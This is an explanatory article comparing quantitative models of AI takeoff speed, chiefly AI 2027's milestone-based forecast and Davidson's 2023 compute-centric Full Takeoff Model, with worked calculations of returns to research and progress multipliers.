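# AI 2027's takeoff model compared with other quantitative models of AI takeoff

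## What a takeoff model calculates

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff models all use equations or estimates to calculate how long that period would last. If AI systems did the research themselves, each improvement in AI would also make them better at research, which could lead to further improvements.

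The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointing out that even fully automated research may not cause such an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the work has to wait for something that AI cannot supply. Most takeoff modelling is an attempt to quantify these obstacles.

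Interest in such models grew with AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) provides the quantitative support for the scenario's last and fastest period, which lasts about a year in the paper's median case. Other researchers have modelled the same period using different assumptions and estimated quite different speeds.

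### Timelines and takeoff

Forecasters distinguish timelines, meaning when AI will first be able to do the coding, or all of the research, at a leading AI company, from takeoff, meaning what happens after that. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate in one forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, which they define as an AI that does the best engineer's coding work, much faster and in many copies. In their takeoff forecast, they assume it arrives in March 2027 and forecast what follows.

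A takeoff estimate can be right even if the predicted date of automated research is wrong. Someone could expect automated research in 2045 and a takeoff of a few months, or automated research within two years and superintelligence decades later.

There is also much less evidence about takeoff than about timelines. Timeline forecasts can extend trends, such as the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, but nobody has yet observed a research programme that runs without people. In the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 models, Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the new model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines. He also thought that, at that stage, disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular number in the model.

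The two questions are not fully independent. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because some of the same parameters govern how much automation helps before and after the start. Kokotajlo was unsure that this is right, because if automation comes late, the world will already have enormous amounts of computing power, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

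### Software, compute and the speed of research

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide progress in AI into hardware (the amount of computing power, or "compute", in use) and software (the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable systems). They concentrate on software because its feedback is quicker. A better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once, while a better chip design has to be manufactured first. Much of the literature is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data accelerate AI progress on a fixed stock of chips.

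Tracking such a process requires a measure of how good the software is. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to a base year. If training a model to a certain test score took 1,000 units of compute in the base year and takes 250 now, software efficiency has risen from 1 to 4. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. Matching GPT-2 is a narrow measure because it tracks how well a model predicts text. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would include the abilities people actually use and allow for gains that depend on the size of the model.

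Effective compute combines the two sources of progress into one number by multiplying training compute by software efficiency. If a company trains a model with 10 times the compute of the base year, and its software is 4 times as efficient, its effective compute is 40 times the base. The model should be about as capable as one trained with the base year's methods on 40 times the compute. In a software intelligence explosion, the amount of hardware stays fixed, and all the growth in effective compute comes from software.

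Training finished models usually takes up less than half of an AI company's computing power. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, as distinct from the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and about 90% for experiments. The estimate counts as an experiment any training that did not directly shape a released model, and it is unclear exactly what made up the 90%. Experiment compute matters to takeoff because the number of AI researchers may grow much faster than the number of chips. If the number of researchers grows tenfold and experiment compute stays the same, each researcher has a tenth as much to work with. Researchers disagree sharply about how much this would slow progress.

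The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the same leading company, one that uses AI in its research and one that may not, with neither allowed to add much compute. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. (The AI Futures Project later renamed it "uplift".)

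A multiplier describes the speed-up of research as a whole, so it can be far smaller than the speed-up of any one task. For example, if writing code takes half of a project's time, and waiting for experiments and thinking about the results take the other half, AI that cuts the coding time to nothing only doubles the project's speed.

On fixed hardware, progress keeps accelerating only if the multiplier keeps rising fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so a high multiplier alone does not produce an explosion. A company whose multiplier stayed at 5 would improve quickly at first, but it would use up the easy ideas five times sooner, and its rate of improvement would fall as the remaining ones got harder.

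### Returns to research and the doubling ratio

Most takeoff models are built around this balance between better researchers and harder problems. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates it with a toy model in its 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

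Now suppose that the next doubling takes six papers, and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. The problems are getting harder faster than the workforce is growing, so progress keeps slowing. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that the number of papers required keeps rising by half each time. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is where the number of papers required exactly doubles each time, because the workforce doubles too and every doubling takes equally long.

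The models express this with a parameter called returns to research, r, which is the number of times research output doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever put into the field. Output is proportional to (cumulative effort)^r. If r = 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples output. If r = 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for output to double.

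In principle, the return to research, r, can be calculated from two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues show that when software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, r would be about 1.6.

The doubling ratio, b, is the length of one doubling of research speed divided by the length of the previous doubling. One can derive b from r in three steps.

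1. Output grows as cumulative effort to the power r. To double output, cumulative effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Since the total grows by that factor at every doubling, the new work that each doubling requires is also 2^(1/r) times the work that the previous one required.
3. AI is doing the research, and it has just become twice as productive, so the work gets done at twice the speed. Dividing by 2 gives the ratio of the times:

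b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling is shorter than the last if r is above 1, which puts b below 1, and longer if r is below 1. In the toy model, requirements that triple give r = 0.63 and b = 1.5, so the doublings get longer. Requirements that rise by half give r = 1.71 and b = 0.75, so the doublings get shorter.

Step 3 is somewhat doubtful because it treats the "output" in the definition of r as the speed of research, while the data often measure something else, such as how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed score. Halving that compute does not obviously make AI twice as good at research. Forethought acknowledges that a value of r above 1 for training efficiency is not straightforwardly a condition for an explosion, but treats it as a rough indicator. Its own definition counts any gain in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output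 as running twice as many copies would. This is the right quantity for the formula, but it is hard to measure, so two estimates of r may be measuring different things.

Forethought argues that r should be a fixed number because people tend to find the easy ideas first and a typical idea improves software by some percentage, so steady growth in cumulative work goes with steady growth in output, at a different rate. Economists call models semi-endogenous when research effort produces progress but each further step takes more effort. Forethought also points to experience curves, the regular fall in a product's cost as producers make more of it, which have held for decades in transistors and solar panels. This evidence is fairly distant, because experience curves relate cost to units produced and much of the saving may come from practice on the factory floor, although research spending on transistors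 and solar panels also grew exponentially. Forethought concedes that the pattern could be an artefact, and that a mistake here could overturn its analysis.

### Ten doublings

Small differences in r have large effects. The table below shows how long ten doublings of research speed would take if the first took one month. Ten doublings would make research 1,024 times faster than at the start. The figures are calculated from the formula for b and are not the output of any model.

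| r | b | Length of the fifth doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0.64 | 5 days | 14 hours | 2.8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 5.2 months | 26 months |

The top row uses one of the two values of r that the AI Futures Project says went into the AI 2027 model. The bottom row uses the doubling ratio from the median case of that model's successor, assuming that only AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments improves.

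These calculations assume that r stays constant, that software efficiency has no ceiling, and that AI does all of the research from the first day. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would also take only 2.8 months. That is physically impossible, so at some point r must fall or efficiency must reach a ceiling. A tenth doubling in 14 hours is also hard to reconcile with training runs, which can take months today. Forethought lists training time among the main obstacles to an explosion, but replies that runs could get shorter as algorithms improve. If people still do part of the work, doubling the AI's ability does not double the speed of research, and step 3 of the derivation fails. The times in the table could also be too long, because a company that keeps adding chips during takeoff would progress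 faster.

The initial doubling time of one month is also an assumption. Forethought uses the same figure in one of its own examples and calls it illustrative. It estimated that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, when people did most of the research. Starting from six months multiplies every total in the table by six, so ten doublings take about 17 months at r = 2.77 and 13 years at b = 1.2. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on b, on how fast research is going when AI takes it over, and on how many doublings it then takes to reach superintelligence.

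### Four families of model

The models fall into four families according to where they get these numbers. AI 2027's forecast uses a list of milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland judge how long people alone would need to get from each one to the next, then shorten that time by the progress multiplier. Compute-based simulations, chiefly Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and the GATE model that the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, start from an estimate of the effective compute that full automation would need and calculate how automating more and more tasks speeds up progress toward it. Growth-equation models, including those of Forethought and of Cunningham and colleagues, use no milestones and calculate how strong the returns to research must be for progress to accelerate unaided. The AI Futures Model extrapolates a benchmark trend until coding is automated, then projects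 the growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at picking experiments and learning from them.

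## AI 2027's forecast from milestones and judged multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland place two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, which leaves three gaps to estimate. A short simulation combines the time people alone would need to cross each gap with the progress multipliers at its start and end. They chose this method partly because they are wary of using equations fitted to past data to predict qualitatively new abilities, though they see the two approaches as complementary.

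AI 2027 estimates human time by imagining a company that has just built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. The company's research staff and hardware stay the same size, and no training run may use more computation than the one that produced the superhuman coder, so further progress has to come from people finding better algorithms and data.

### The milestones

Under the full definition of a superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The system need not be good at choosing or interpreting experiments. Elite scientists typically make those decisions, and large teams of AI agents carry them out.

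A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standards of speed and number, but for the whole job of the best human researcher. In a discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay critical of the forecast, one participant was startled to hear that such a system would have to beat people at basically everything except vision. Someone from the AI 2027 side replied that the milestone was meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research.

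The superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this gap as a ratio, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the superintelligent AI researcher's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence must meet a similar standard in every cognitive task, and it is compared with the best people in a whole profession, while the earlier milestones compare AI with the staff of one company.

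### How long people alone would need

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four ways people might get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already is one, or very nearly, because people are poor at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 25% chance that engineers would only have to build new training environments, such as exercises in predicting an experiment's result before it runs. That might take people two years. They give a 30% chance that those environments would need much more computing power, so people would first have to make training more efficient, which might take about five years. The remaining 30% is for a scientific obstacle, for instance that research, unlike coding, requires learning from very little data. They guess about five years here too, since researchers overcame several comparable barriers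 in game-playing AI within a decade.

Combined, these cases give a 15% chance of zero years. Otherwise, the time has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years, and follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. AI 2027 accounts for diminishing returns in this estimate only through its authors' intuition.

AI 2027 explicitly calculates diminishing returns for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. It measures research in research-years, each equal to a year of work at the 2025 pace.

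1. By the time AI can match the company's median researcher, they estimate, the field will have accumulated about 10 research-years of work.
2. People would need about 5 more years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. Cumulative effort rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5.
3. The next gap is by definition twice as large. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that every doubling of cumulative effort improves AI's research labour by the same factor, so a gap twice as large takes twice as many doublings. Effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over, which is 2.25.
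4. Multiplying 15 by 2.25 gives about 34 research-years. Subtracting the 15 already done leaves 19.

The 19-year estimate depends heavily on the 5-year guess in step 2, which has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The same steps give 2.3 years if that guess is 1 year and about 390 years if it is 25. The published interval for the gap is 2.3 to 380 years, so almost all of that range comes from uncertainty in this one guess, which the formula amplifies.

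AI 2027 estimates that going from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence takes a little less than another jump of this size to surpass a whole field, and about half a jump more to extend the ability to all cognitive tasks. It raises the total from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps to allow for an expected change in the returns to research along the way. With every input at its median, the formula gives about 80 years. The simulated median is 95 years because the size of the jump and the time spent on earlier gaps both vary. The 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and AI 2027 describes the upper end as probably too high.

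The three medians add up to 118 years of human research, which *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes as "well over a century". In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland called these medians the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask the question. Nobody has experience of a company that has a superhuman coder but does its research without it.

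### Reproducing the medians by hand

The calculation divides human-only time by the multiplier. Lifland explains in the interview that this is legitimate because the human estimate and the multiplier both describe research from the same starting point, where the remaining ideas are equally hard to find. He now thinks the separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive used multipliers incorrectly. In that forecast, a multiplier of 2 doubled the speed of software progress, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find in the meantime.

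The multipliers at the four milestones are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so that equal steps across a gap raise the multiplier by equal percentages. Halfway from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, for example, it stands at about 11. Call the human-only time for a gap Y, the multiplier at its start m1 and the multiplier at its end m2. When a fraction p of the work is done, the multiplier is m1 × (m2/m1)^p. Dividing each small slice of Y by the multiplier at that point and adding up the slices gives:

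time = (Y/m1) × (1 − m1/m2) / ln(m2/m1)

If the multiplier never rose, the gap would take Y/m1 years. The rest of the formula accounts for the time saved as the multiplier rises. For the gap after the superhuman coder, Y/m1 is 4/5, or 0.8 years, and the rising multiplier cuts that in half.

| Gap | Human-only years (Y) | Multiplier at start and end | Years by the formula | Published median, in years |
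|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The mismatch in the top row comes from the 15% chance that the gap takes no time. The 4 years are the median of the other 85% of cases. Including the zero-time cases lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, and the formula then gives 0.34 years. With the same correction, the 90th percentile is 0.96 years, compared with the published 0.95.

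The published medians for the three gaps sum to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, thirteen months after the superhuman coder. The figures differ because the medians of lopsided distributions generally don't sum to the median of the total. Suppose a gap is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 12 months, so its median is 3. Two such gaps have nine equally likely totals, and the middle one is 13 months, more than twice the sum of the medians, because a single slow gap delays the whole sequence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's distributions have far longer tails than this example. The AI 2027 story has superintelligence arriving earlier, in December 2027, because the plot was fixed before the forecast was final.

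### Where the multipliers come from

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes the evidence in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Some of it comes from armchair attempts to list ways intelligence could speed up research on a fixed amount of compute. The rest comes from surveys in which researchers mostly expected AI help to make them somewhat faster. Compounding these gains produces the short takeoff.

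AI 2027 gets the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 by multiplying estimates of several effects. A company with almost instant coding could concentrate its chips on its most important project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one AI might share blind spots (a factor of 0.8 to 1). The product is about 5.8, which AI 2027 lowers to 5.

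Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* objects that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. A fivefold speed-up would require AI to automate well over 80% of the work of AI research, or to help in other ways, such as choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to objections of this kind that a task's share of researchers' time today does not cap the speed-up, since better experiments produce faster progress even if each takes as long as before to carry out. This reply is good for the later milestones but weaker for the superhuman coder, which by definition excels only at carrying out experiments. But a smaller multiplier there would not change the forecast much. With a multiplier of 2.5 and everything else unchanged, the formula would give seven and a half months for the gap instead of just under five.

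The multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher matters more, because the two later ones are multiples of it. The authors tried three methods:

- Extending the list of gains gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.
- Building up from survey answers gave 26. They started from a sevenfold gain for a staff working 30 times faster on the same chips, a figure extrapolated from informal polls about working with less compute. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and took something off for lost diversity.
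- Adjusting an earlier survey gave 24. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies had estimated how much faster AI would advance if each colleague had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ran from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. The authors doubled this to count software progress alone, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality.

Kokotajlo and Lifland draw some confidence from the agreement between the two methods' estimates, 26 and 24. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from their own survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Listing gains, the method that produced the 5 for the superhuman coder, gave a wildly wrong result here, and they concede that this is a reason to think the 5 may be too high.

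The next multiplier is based on answers from the same eight people. Their median estimate was that, considering only research taste, a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human researcher, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. This assumes that the ratio between a company's best and median researchers continues to hold well beyond the best human. The same reasoning would give a further factor of about 18 for superintelligence, but AI 2027 reduces it to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, bringing the multiplier to 2,000.

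Second Thoughts illustrates what the scenario's slightly higher final multiplier of 2,500 would require. AI could reach it by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

### The returns to research implied by the forecast

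Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply a value for the returns to research, r, in each of the last two gaps, with the progress multiplier as the output. They did not start from a value of r.

Between the superhuman and superintelligent AI researcher milestones, cumulative effort rises from 15 to 34 research-years (1.18 doublings) and the multiplier rises tenfold (3.32 doublings), so r is about 2.8 (3.32/1.18). Between superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence, effort rises from 34 to 129 research-years (1.92 doublings) and the multiplier rises eightfold (3 doublings), so r is 1.56. Both values are above 1, and the corresponding doubling ratios are 0.64 and 0.78.

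The fall in r from about 2.8 to 1.56 comes from two adjustments the authors made, by judgement, for changing returns. They raised 1.25 jumps to 1.5 and cut the factor of 18 to 8.

AI 2027's own figure of r = 4 covers an earlier stretch, from an AI that matches the median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher. Effort rises from 10 to 15 over that stretch, or about 0.6 doublings, and AI 2027 assumes the multiplier rises about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. The same increase in effort raises the multiplier less above the human range, because AI 2027 counts only the 3.25-fold gain from research taste there.

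All these values depend on the guess that people would need 5 years for that stretch. AI 2027 also considers a case in which they would need 10. In that case, r for the stretch is about 2.3, and the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher takes 60 human-only years instead of 19. At the same multipliers, that step would last about eleven months instead of under four.

### Uncertainty, and what the simulation leaves out

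The forecast's 80% intervals are very wide. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, these intervals run from that month to March 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, from May 2027 to 2034 for the superintelligent AI researcher, and from June 2027 to some time after 2100 for superintelligence. The forecast therefore gives at least a 10% chance that superintelligence takes more than 70 years, even though its median is about a year. Readers of the accompanying chart could easily miss this because, as *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* observes, the plotted probability seems to drop to zero around the start of 2032.

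These intervals leave out a large source of uncertainty because the simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the multipliers fixed, which AI 2027 lists as a limitation. Its survey-based method gave a range of 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. If the two later multipliers scale with it, the formula's total for all three gaps is 2.1 years at a multiplier of 8 and under four months at 139, compared with 0.86 years at 25.

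AI 2027 also leaves out growth in the company's computing power, both for training and for experiments. If anything, this makes the forecast too slow. The omission matters most in the long tail of slow takeoffs, because a company can add only so many chips in a year but would be very unlikely to keep the same stock of hardware for decades.

Kokotajlo estimated some of the parameters and Lifland estimated others, because neither had time to estimate them all. The result is closer to Kokotajlo's view. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable given how little evidence there is.

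### Slower estimates from FutureSearch and from the authors

Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, also estimated two of the gaps. Four forecasters put the time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher at 0.55 years (range 0 to 2.1), compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Three put the next step, to superintelligent AI researcher, at 1 year (range 0.1 to 2.1), assuming the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for that step is also 0.3 years, but their forecast has a longer tail, with a 10% chance that the superintelligent AI researcher arrives in 2034 or later.

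FutureSearch's forecasters thought people alone would need 11.5 years for this step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, yet their overall forecast was slower. They must therefore have expected much less help from AI. Their forecast fits 11.5 years of work into one year, an average speed-up of about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an average of about 64, and their multiplier is already 25 at the start of the step. The medians come from three people, so dividing them gives only an approximate speed-up, but the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

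Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, explain why FutureSearch expects slower progress. Experiments can take weeks or months, and researchers need a great deal of context about their organisation and the world. Both would lower the multiplier. Schwarz and colleagues also doubt that leading companies will devote most of their resources to AI for internal use when consumer products bring in revenue, and they expect governments to intervene if the process takes longer than in the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation does not cover these choices by companies and governments.

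In October 2025, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on speeding up its own research, and treated this as light evidence that a research-driven takeoff would be much slower than in AI 2027. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* of April 2026, Schwarz moved his forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031 and was less sure that the obstacles would slow development so much, but he gave no new figures for takeoff.

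AI Futures Project now expects a slower takeoff too. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation applies the pace of progress before automation to the whole scenario, so it does not test the multipliers that drive the takeoff itself. By the time of the AXRP interview, AI Futures Project had replaced the forecast with its new model, and Lifland's median for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was two years, with about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. He now counts from a less demanding milestone, an AI that can replace a company's coders without having to be 30 times faster and more numerous, so part of the extra year may come from starting earlier.

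## Davidson's 2023 simulation of compute and automation

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model calculates AI's speed-up of research from the share of tasks that AI can do and the computing power available to run it. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead judged the speed-up at each milestone. Davidson built the model at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses it to estimate a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

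### What counts as 20% and 100%

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak, but not the physical repair. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations that made it a priority could profitably adapt the work to AI in less than a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

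The starting point of 20% is a compromise between 5%, which AI might reach through a single success such as automated driving, and 50%, by which point AI might already have transformed the economy. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to labour, so AI at 20% could add roughly $10 trillion a year. The end point requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It could be a collection of narrower systems. AI 2027's takeoff continues well past this point, to superintelligence.

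### The distance

Davidson measures the gap between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them by the effective compute needed to train each. The unit is one FLOP, a basic arithmetic operation, carried out with 2020 algorithms. The model's defaults are 10^32 FLOP for the first and 10^36 for the second. Davidson calls this 10,000-fold difference, or four orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap.

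The larger requirement builds on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which estimated how much computation transformative AI would need from comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts from Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP and multiplies it by ten because AGI is probably harder to build. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

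The evidence on the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. The gap could be larger if the hardest tasks require training in which AI thinks for months, rather than seconds, about each example.

Comparisons with human brains suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating, which Davidson admits is heroic, a brain ten times larger would be associated with 120 extra points, and the corresponding increase in training compute is a factor of 10 to 100. But this comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, which may let it automate many tasks long before it can do the rest. Conversely, if automating part of a job is awkward in practice, AI might not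 automate 20% of tasks until it is nearly capable of automating all of them. Davidson chooses four orders of magnitude as a compromise between these arguments and considers anything from one to eight plausible.

### The speed without automation

The effective compute of the largest training run, E, is the product of software efficiency (S), computation per dollar (H) and dollars spent (D):

E = S × H × D

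When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, so the takeoff time is approximately:

time = gap / [g(S) + g(H) + g(D)]

Here g is a growth rate, averaged over the crossing and expressed in orders of magnitude per year.

Software and hardware both improve through research with diminishing returns. From historical data on research spending, Davidson estimates that the return to research, r, is 1.25 for software efficiency and 5 for computation per dollar:

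S ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25

H ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^5

If cumulative software spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. The value of 1.25 is based on an uncertain estimate of past spending and an assumption that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years. Most measurements in particular areas of AI gave doubling times of one to two years, but Davidson chose a slower rate for AGI.

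Hardware research has higher returns, but cumulative spending on it responds slowly to increases in annual spending. If growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17% a year, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

Investment accelerates once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point that Davidson calls "wake-up". The largest training run then uses a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips until that share reaches a cap. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, or about 0.5 on average. At the average rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. This calculation assumes that companies demonstrate each new AI but never put it to work.

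### The automation loop

The full simulation puts the AI to work. It repeats four steps:

1. Multiply S, H and D to get the effective compute of the largest training run, and read off the share of tasks that AI can perform at that level.
2. Combine the work of AI and people to get the output of the economy, of hardware research and of software research.
3. Add the new research to the cumulative totals, and raise S and H accordingly.
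4. Update spending on training for the growth of the economy and of AI investment. The new S, H and D give a higher E, so AI can perform more tasks in the next round.

Step 2 determines how much partial automation helps. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary on a version of the model's website, gives each of the three activities its own production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity of substitution is how easily one input can replace another. A simplified function, without machinery, looks like this:

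Y = [x × (C/x)^ρ + (1 − x) × (L/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, x is the share of tasks that AI has automated, and C and L are the amounts of AI and human labour. People move to the tasks that AI cannot do, so each of those gets L/(1 − x) of human labour. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the strength of the bottleneck. If ρ were 1, the two kinds of labour would add up. Davidson uses −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. When the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited AI labour on some tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage of human labour on the others.

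Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People can now give the other half twice as much attention, and if AI only keeps pace with them on its own half, output doubles. In general, the gain is 1/(1 − x). If AI labour is unlimited, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and the gain becomes:

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^3 when ρ = −0.5

Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by two to eight. Automating 20% multiplies it by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. For research, these are immediate gains in the work done each year, before the problems get harder.

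In the full model, some tasks can be done only by machinery, not by people or AI. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of machinery. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional machinery would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be doing 40% of those in AI research.

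Without automation, the full model takes about 12 years to cross the default gap, longer than in the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation cuts this to about five years. The speed-up is only about 2.5 times, despite the large gains near the end, because most of the time passes before AI has automated very much. For example, if the automated share x rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap and progress is 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would be without automation, the crossing takes 40% as long. Three quarters of that time is spent on the first half of the distance.

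### The published distribution

The model gives five years when every setting is at Davidson's best guess. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch programmed the model and also ran it with 10,000 samples of the settings. For the runs that reach full automation by 2100, the table shows the number of years from 20% to 100% automation next to Davidson's own estimates, which allow for what the model leaves out.

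| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI research | Davidson's estimate, whole economy | Davidson's estimate, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

"AI research" here includes both software and hardware research. Its interval is longer because AI can perform 20% of research tasks earlier, when automation speeds up progress less.

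The simulated median for the whole economy is below five years for two reasons. Some combinations of settings imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which Davidson thought was false in 2023. Redrawing them lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff to about four years. The possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work accounts for the remaining year of the reduction. The median also varies between versions of the model, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years.

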